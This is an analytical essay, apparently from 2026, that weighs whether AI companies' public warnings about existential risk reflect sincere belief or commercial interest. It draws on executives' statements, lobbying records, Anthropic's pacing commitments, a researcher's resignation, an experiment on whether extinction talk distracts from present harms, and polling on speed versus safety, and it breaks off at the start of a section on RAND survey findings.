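The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their warnings. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. If AI companies believe their warnings, he writes, they should stop work and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. He calls the practice "doom trolling".

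Newport leaves out people who sincerely accept the entry argument and so think that stopping would make things worse. One of his readers added in a comment that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks, yet neither stopped nor spoke up. If that is how companies usually treat a danger they believe in, belief alone doesn't explain why AI companies publicise the dangers of AI. It helps to look at when they give these warnings, who hears them and what the companies lose by giving them.

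### Before there was anything to sell

Some of the warnings are much older than the products. In 2011, a year after DeepMind began, its co-founder Shane Legg named AI as his top risk for the century. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That was three months before he emailed Elon Musk about starting an AI lab, and more than seven years before ChatGPT. Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, well before Anthropic existed.

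Nobody could have written these warnings to sell a chatbot, but they could have helped attract donors and staff. Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014, and anyone who wanted his backing had an incentive to share his fears.

Private behaviour is better evidence of belief than public warnings, because there is no public to impress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile of Amodei by The Information, reports that before OpenAI began training GPT-3, his safety team there worried that the model might reach AGI, and that this worry delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. He also wrote memos on a computer with no connection to outside networks and handed out printed copies. GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI, but the team's fear was probably sincere, since they let it delay such a large investment.

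Altman's public warnings faded as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, the only specific downside he named was disruption to jobs. If the warnings were marketing, they should have grown stronger, since OpenAI had far more to sell in 2024 than in 2015. He may have changed his mind after seeing that ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, or he may have found that investors and customers dislike talk of extinction.

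### Who signed what in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signers called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The head of an AI company who signed the letter was asking for a halt to his own work, while the statement did not commit its signers to any action.

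| Person | Position at the time | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Headed OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Headed Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Headed Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Was starting xAI | Yes | No |
| Yoshua Bengio | University researcher | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google that May | No | Yes |
| Kevin Scott | Microsoft's chief technology officer | No | Yes |
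| Mark Zuckerberg | Headed Meta | No | No |
| Jensen Huang | Headed Nvidia | No | No |

The heads of the three leading labs all signed the statement but did not sign the letter. This could mean that they believed in the danger but did not want to stop, or that they wanted the publicity without having to stop. Hinton also signed only the statement, which is a reason not to read too much into their choices. He had no model to sell, and had left Google so that he could speak freely about a catastrophe he considered 10% to 20% likely, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

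Amodei has written that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. The argument is reasonable, though he made it three years later. A freeze at GPT-4's level would also have kept Anthropic behind OpenAI.

Musk's signature looks more self-interested, because he was setting up xAI that same month and a pause in frontier development would have given him time to catch up. He did not strictly break the letter's terms, since the model xAI released that November was weaker than GPT-4. He may still have believed what the letter said, as in 2024 he backed California's SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI as well as its rivals.

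### Whether fear is an industry strategy

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making and gets much of its money from foundations, argues that existential risk is a corporate strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), begins with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette executives agreed to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and Meta and YouTube used the same defence in 2026 when plaintiffs accused them of designing addictive products. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention away from present harms by talking about enormous future ones, a tactic that even the nuclear industry never tried.

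His evidence is mostly about timing. Neither the US government's 2016 list of AI risks nor the European Commission's 2021 list included the collapse of society. In March 2023 executives including Musk called for a pause, but none of them paused. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act, which the companies had regarded as a serious threat to their profits.

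The dates show that politicians took up the warnings, but ChatGPT also came out between 2021 and 2023 and would have changed officials' worries by itself. The AI Act is a poor example of the strategy at work. After the warnings, European legislators added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, including tests for large-scale risks, and those duties fall on the companies that had given the warnings. The Commission proposed delaying and loosening parts of the Act in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and mainly to make Europe more competitive.

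Part of Kayser-Bril's case is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI does now. This claim is about the effect on audiences, so a company's motives can't settle it. His account of those motives is more cautious than his headline. He thinks a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza is unlikely, and suggests that executives simply saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

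The largest technology companies mostly aren't the keenest to promote fear of AI, which suggests that fear isn't a strategy of the whole industry. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Huang told The New Yorker that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

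This is enough to reject the idea of a plot by Big Tech, but it does not clear OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend far more on selling the most advanced models and on finding investors to pay for them. Microsoft can also sound calm while it profits from OpenAI's reputation. Sounding calm is no better proof of honesty than sounding alarmed, since Huang sells more chips if nobody slows down.

### Altman's licensing proposal

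Altman's testimony of May 2023 is often cited as an example of attempted regulatory capture. He told senators that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. If OpenAI could get a licence easily and newcomers could not, the scheme would have protected its lead. But he also asked the senators to spare smaller companies. More importantly, a company that wanted licensing in order to shut out rivals would be expected to keep asking for it, and OpenAI did not.

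OpenAI resisted binding rules as they came closer. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials the previous year so that its general-purpose models would not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 it asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership and relief from state laws, and Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

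In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper with ideas on subjects ranging from taxes to the length of the working day. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics saw the paper as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". By September Altman wanted mandatory national safety rules again.

Ordinary lobbying explains this record better than a plan to capture licensing does. OpenAI tended to favour strict rules when they were a distant prospect and to oppose them once somebody had drafted them. A company that sincerely feared its own product might do the same if it thought each bill was bad, but that explanation becomes less plausible with each bill it opposes. OpenAI's response when Congress next considers mandatory tests will be better evidence of Altman's present view than his statements are.

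### The Chinese project nobody could find

Altman was warning about a rival, not about AI, when he spoke of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and this is the clearest case of a threat used to raise money. The New Yorker reported it in April 2026 after a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the article in the Lawfare podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, including how Altman sells OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors and the public.

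Altman repeated the claim to American intelligence officials from 2017 onwards, as a reason to give OpenAI billions of dollars. When they asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things", according to the summary in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026, Free Press Journal) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the project. The official who called the project a sales pitch had concluded that Altman made it up, according to Futurism.

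That conclusion goes further than the words "sales pitch", since a person can base a pitch on a rumour he half believes, and China had published an ambitious AI plan in July 2017. But Altman made a specific claim to people who could check it, used it to ask for money and offered no source. His fear of AI in 2015 may have been real, but it isn't evidence for what he said about China two years later.

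The journalist Robert Wright has long criticised both Altman and Amodei for hostility to China, and in his NonZero Newsletter he judges Amodei's to be more ideological and less opportunistic. The profile that 凤凰网 translated supports this view, reporting that Amodei once refused to travel to China because he feared being kidnapped there. That fear did not benefit Anthropic, but the chip controls he favours do, because they hold back Chinese competitors, so on that policy his belief and his company's interest coincide.

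### What Anthropic promised to do alone

Amodei's two essays on pacing are a better test than most, because they give numbers for what Anthropic would do and what it wanted from others. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Within hours Altman promised to bring in outside evaluators too, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, pointed out that Musk gave up nothing by posting this.

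In November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. He also announced what Anthropic would do without a law.

| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Gives them access like that of employees | A law requiring every frontier company to do so |
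| Wait before a new model helps to improve its successors | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend it |
| Slower training | Starts its next model at least six weeks late, in January | Shared limits, which need government support |
| Coordination with China | No commitment of its own | Talks between governments, with chip controls kept in place |

The 14-day wait slows Anthropic only a little at present. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a finding by METR, which supplies Anthropic's evaluators, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If so, a company that gave up AI entirely for 14 days would lose about a week of progress at its present pace. Anthropic gives up only its newest model, so it probably loses less. It would lose more if each new model sped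 up research much more than the last, which is also when a wait would do the most good.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the companies to stop, was scathing about Anthropic's 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that humanity would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days if six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, and if nothing at all happens during each wait. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should accept any delay it can get, whatever its rivals do. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately working on the next.

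The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company used it to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Some of that work also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft.

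Lotz notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a company has good reason to avoid bad news. The Straits Times reported that the shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, after falling below their offer price the week before. One day's price movement can have many causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

### What a leader gains from slowing down

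Dave Karpf mainly criticized the September essay for relying on the AI industry to regulate itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the race. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead and sells its current models for longer. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage".

The waiting period favours the leader less clearly. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so it seems that it would mainly delay whoever is ahead, while a follower that is only catching up could use its new model immediately. Lawfare notes that he also wants lighter rules for small companies that are not at the frontier. This suggests that he is not trying to keep start-ups out, though lighter rules for small companies would not help a company large enough to threaten Anthropic.

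Karpf also predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals whenever they constrained it, and compared embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's finding about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress can't settle whether the company's warnings are belief or marketing, because a result that alarms people who fear self-improving AI also makes a company that sells AI look good.

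A leaked bill gives Karpf some support. Anthropic had shared the draft federal legislation with a few congressional offices before it reached the press in October. Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that the pacing ideas were too new to have become legal text. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering such a draft as late as September was a very bad sign, because a first draft anchors the bargaining.

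Six weeks later Amodei publicly took a stricter position, writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, which states could exceed in most areas. He also wrote that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. A market leader gains little from either position, since it has the most customers who might sue. So Anthropic revised its proposals, as Karpf predicted, but in a way that put it at some disadvantage. It is not known whether its lobbyists now ask for the same things in private.

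Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about state laws and lawsuits. His objection to the November essay is more about whether safety standards are adequate than about Amodei's motives, and it doesn't require Amodei to be lying. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, and so draws its rivals into both races. Mowshowitz thinks this strategy is not worth pursuing if the safety standard at the top is still "woefully inadequate", as he believes it is. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes in a footnote.

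The technology blogger Trent (2026) calls the warnings marketing in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. He points out that the September essay came within days of a researcher's alarming resignation and an Anthropic report on criminals' use of Claude. "It is the product", he writes of the company's talk of danger. He also calls its idea of pacing a moat, a barrier against competitors. Building a moat is a different aim from marketing because it requires Congress to pass legislation, and headlines alone would not be enough.

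Anthropic's investors don't behave as if warnings of catastrophe help sales. At a private meeting in 2026, a director suggested a campaign about AI's promise in areas such as drug discovery, because public opinion of AI had sunk so low. Amodei refused, saying that this time the issue was closer to human survival, according to the profile in 凤凰网.

Anthropic's advertising does use fear, though. During the 2026 World Cup, it ran a television commercial that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones, and urged people to ask hard questions about AI. Such a commercial promotes the company that asks the questions, and a reputation for care can win customers even if fear of AI drives others away. Amodei has faced accusations of using fear as marketing all year. When he called in June for mandatory tests of dangerous models, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of locking in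 its dominance and using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation Trent mentions, was a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that the companies' safety work, which he did not call fake, could not withstand the competitive pressure, that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because a rival would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

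Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Two other Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account, one calling it "broadly accurate".

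Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon denied his fears were a "marketing stunt". It would have been a strange stunt, because a company promoting itself as the responsible choice gains nothing when a departing employee tells 100 million people that it is irresponsible, or when a senior scientist says it has no plan, and because both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

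Jan Leike left OpenAI with a warning in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with one in February 2026, before Coxon did the same. Their posts reached a small fraction of Coxon's audience. Lichtenberg points out that audience size is no evidence of truth, since true and false alarms can spread in the same way. People who keep warning after they leave provide better evidence of sincere belief than current executives do, although not all of them gave up their stake in AI. Leike moved to Anthropic, while Hinton and Coxon left the industry.

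Researchers can be sincere even if the people who run their companies are not. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Should we pace AI self-improvement* (Fist and Khan) records that when employees of the frontier companies called for pacing in July, the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, which required much less of the companies than slowing down would.

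Amodei was more guarded than Hubinger. In September the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, who heads Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute and campaigns for a halt, wrote in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had meant Anthropic in particular. According to Soares, Amodei came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei had earlier put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%.

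Marketing can't easily explain this exchange, because a man who sold AI by frightening people would have said yes on national television. Belief alone doesn't explain it either, since someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of disaster could also have simply said yes. Amodei sounded like a chief executive who held an alarming belief but, with a share sale ahead of him, did not want to state it in its most alarming form.

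### Belief that happens to pay

A company's warnings can serve its interests without anyone in the company lying, partly because of who chooses to found AI companies. Among people who could found one, those who think AGI is harmless would have no reason to devote a company to safety, and those who think it will almost certainly kill everyone would refuse to build it. The founders would be people who think the danger is serious and believe they can reduce it. They may all be honest, but outsiders can learn little from their agreement about the real size of the risk, because nobody with a different opinion would have started such a company.

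Hiring works in a similar way. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, described the idea of AGI as a way to recruit staff as well as to drive investment and sales. A company that talks seriously about catastrophe will attract people who take it seriously, and they will repeat the warnings because they believe them.

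Motivated reasoning affects people who already work at AI companies. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at the company three years earlier. Employees there have to judge how dangerous their work is, and they stand to get rich if they decide it is safe enough to continue. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The people who would have to reach that conclusion would lose the most from it, and they could sincerely fail to reach it for years.

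Companies also tend to keep the warnings that require little of them. The extinction statement got signatures that the pause letter did not. OpenAI stopped asking for the licensing agency Altman had proposed once governments were writing rules. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, and adopted a 14-day wait while recommending one of 60 to 90 days. Any of these decisions could have been honest. But if a company drops its demanding commitments one by one, only undemanding ones will remain in its public language, even if nobody meant to deceive. Kayser-Bril suggests, more mildly, that executives kept telling a story because it worked, which would have the same result.

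People who doubt the warnings can engage in motivated reasoning too. The programmer Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that some critics look for hidden motives because it is disturbing to think that well-informed people really are this worried. His belief that the signers he knows are sincere is weak evidence for anyone who hasn't met them, but his point about the critics is fair, because it is comforting to think of a warning as an advertisement.

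### Which motives the evidence can sort

Big Tech did not invent the fear that AI could cause human extinction. People had that fear before there were AI products, and most of the largest companies have played it down. Hubinger and Coxon almost certainly mean what they say. Amodei very probably believes AI is dangerous, since he let that belief delay money from Microsoft when few people were paying attention.

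Altman's claims have to be judged one by one. He probably believed his early warnings about AI. His warning about a secret Chinese project was a pitch, regardless of what he had heard. His support for regulation has changed so often that OpenAI's lobbying is a better guide to what the company wants. He has also made some sacrifices, including the two-week training pause in August 2026 and the delayed share sale, so it would be wrong to assume that everything he says about safety is for show.

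In other cases, sincere belief can't be separated from self-interest at all. Musk's signature on the pause letter and Amodei's support for chip controls are consistent with both a belief that AI is dangerous and a wish to hold back competitors. The same problem arises with people who say they see no danger. Huang may sincerely think that AI resembles a microwave oven, but he would have good reason to say so even if he didn't.

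A warning is easiest to interpret when a company's beliefs and interests conflict, and Anthropic may soon face such a case. Amodei said the company would extend its training delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January, and that the 14 days might also increase. If Anthropic lengthens either period while a rival is level with it or ahead, and its shareholders object, the marketing explanation will be very hard to defend. If it quietly shortens them, Karpf's prediction will seem much more credible than it does now.

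## How the public responds to each narrative

A company can believe its own warnings about existential risk and still do harm if those warnings distract people from more immediate problems. According to the distraction hypothesis, they already distract people from problems such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the industry, complained in Scientific American that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

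Hearing that AI could cause human extinction might make people and governments lose interest in problems such as biased hiring software. Researchers can test this effect experimentally on the public, but not on governments.

### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) described three online experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

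In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that this question might mix up two judgments, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

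If extinction headlines distract people from immediate risks, those who read them should rate those risks lower. The last column of the table gives the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
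|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
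| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are also positive. In February, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which only just missed significance. This fits the distraction hypothesis, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity might well think that biased software matters less. But the fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. June's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

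In June, every group thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones. Participants rated the two about equally significant if they happened, which is strange because an existential catastrophe would kill everyone. People can rate everything on a list highly, but their attention is limited. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked participants to support a petition for responsible AI. These measures come closer to showing what people would put first, but Hoes and Gilardi based their verdict on the ratings.

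The participants also read five headlines in one sitting, and months of alarming coverage might affect people differently. Legislators, journalists and funders, who decide which problems get hearings, front-page coverage or grants, may not respond as survey volunteers do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

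### Whether governments lost interest in present harms

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument about institutions step by step. In this argument, talk of existential risk raises investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, turns public discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for future AI, all at the expense of people whom AI harms today. They found no evidence that the talk had caused the investment. Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation.

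Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argued in the journal AI and Ethics that fear of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy. They cited Ursula von der Leyen repeating the extinction statement and the choice of Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cited California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft and which covered models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

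These examples show that people who fear extinction gained influence, but not that anyone else lost it. SB 1047 never became law. Most of the paper is a review of 81 academic articles about existential risk from AI, many of which Bareis and colleagues found bold and poorly supported. They searched only for articles on that subject, so they could not tell whether research on present harms had grown or shrunk. They also wrote that Peter Thiel's and Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance had helped bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking. Both men have attacked that agenda, so their influence is better evidence that accelerationists have power in Washington than that people who fear extinction do.

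The lecturer James O'Sullivan made a more careful case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema magazine. He accepted that Biden's executive order on AI dealt with civil rights, labour and discrimination, and that the EU's AI Act regulates present harms, but he objected that governments save their strongest measures for future dangers. Biden's order put its firmest duties on developers of the most capable models, and Britain set up a taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, to work on extreme risks. Comparing the strength of measures is a better test of a government's priorities than counting the topics it covers, because a government can mention discrimination and do nothing about it.

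But the difference in force has another possible explanation. Biden's order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents special powers over industry for national defence. Equally firm duties on makers of biased hiring software would have required other powers, or a vote in Congress. European legislators could write new law, and their AI Act bans some present uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for others, including in hiring and education.

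Britain fits O'Sullivan's argument better. At the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers and one was about threats to democracy and civil rights. The organisers said that existing bodies were better placed to handle problems such as bias. That may be right, but a government that had lost interest in those problems would give the same explanation.

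Funders continued to support groups working on AI's present harms in the first months after the extinction statement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. That November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest. These groups might have received more if extinction had not been in the news.

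In Washington, protections against present and future harms have tended to fall together, and the race narrative has threatened both more than existential-risk claims have. When Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended both its civil rights provisions and its safety tests. The ten-year bar on state AI laws would have blocked rules on fraud and child safety as well as rules on catastrophic risk. To show that existential-risk claims had done similar damage, critics would need to compare how much time and money governments spent on bias, fraud and surveillance before and after spring 2023.

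### Whether the China argument changes minds

Surveys can't show whether Abiri's Regulation Sacrifice is mistaken, but they can show whether people would accept fewer safeguards to stay ahead of China.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early experiment in 2019, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. (GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, was then part of Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford.) All their American respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

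- A National Security Council official urged the country to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking appealed for AI that served all of humanity, alongside the same warning about war.

Respondents then gave their views on two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

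On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view on one barely predicted their view on the other. The official's call to stay ahead had little effect. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but Hawking's had no clear effect, so the effect of Musk's may have come from the messenger or from chance. Even the control group had read that a race was beginning, so the experiment could not show how race talk affects someone who hasn't already heard it.

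America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tested the argument more directly in an undated survey by asking the same question twice. At first, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. Some respondents may have guessed that the pollsters expected a different answer the second time. If the shift was real, the China argument persuaded about one person in seven. Support for speed still fell short of a majority, which the group acknowledged even though it had warned that limits might let China take the lead.

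Other pollsters have each asked people to choose between speed and safety only once. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of his AI commission. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) covers a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) separates Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who don't. The AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels in June, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

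| Poll | Choice for speed | Choice for safety | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 9% | 80% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | 2 in 10 | 8 in 10 |
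| POLITICO, MAGA Trump voters only | Develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | Make AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster | 42% | 42% |
| AI Policy Institute | Help American companies develop AI quickly, with no new reviews | Review advanced models for serious risks before release | 19% | 69% |

The wording of the questions accounts for some of the differences between the polls. Gallup did not mention China, and it offered the option of keeping rules, which sounds less drastic than adding them. Fox gave China as a reason to move fast but did not say that a careful country might fall behind. The AI Policy Institute listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks under the safety option, and mentioned foreign competitors only in the introduction to the question.

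POLITICO told respondents the downside of each choice and got the closest result, though this was among some of Trump's most loyal supporters. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety. Gallup's result is hard to attribute to sponsor bias, since Schmidt had long urged the country to move faster.

A survey of Republican voters by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) shows how much pollsters can limit the results by choosing which answers to offer. Half of the respondents wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines, and 41% wanted the government to approve AI systems before release. The only other answer was "neither", so anyone who favoured voluntary testing or lighter rules had no way to express that view.

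The polling firm Change Research, which works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, asked voters most directly to weigh stricter AI rules against the risk of falling behind China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter rules. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

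The AI Policy Institute also asked about federal oversight in eight different wordings, and its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found support ranging from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest when the question included critics' warning that testing could slow American AI development. Quoting a single figure could therefore mislead readers, but a majority supported oversight under every wording. In 2024, TIME reported an earlier poll by the institute in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred caution to racing ahead.

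### Wanting the lead and the rules

People can want both American leadership and strict rules, but a survey question that makes them choose one can't show this. RAND researchers unintentionally demonstrated this when they published two accounts of the same spring 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults.

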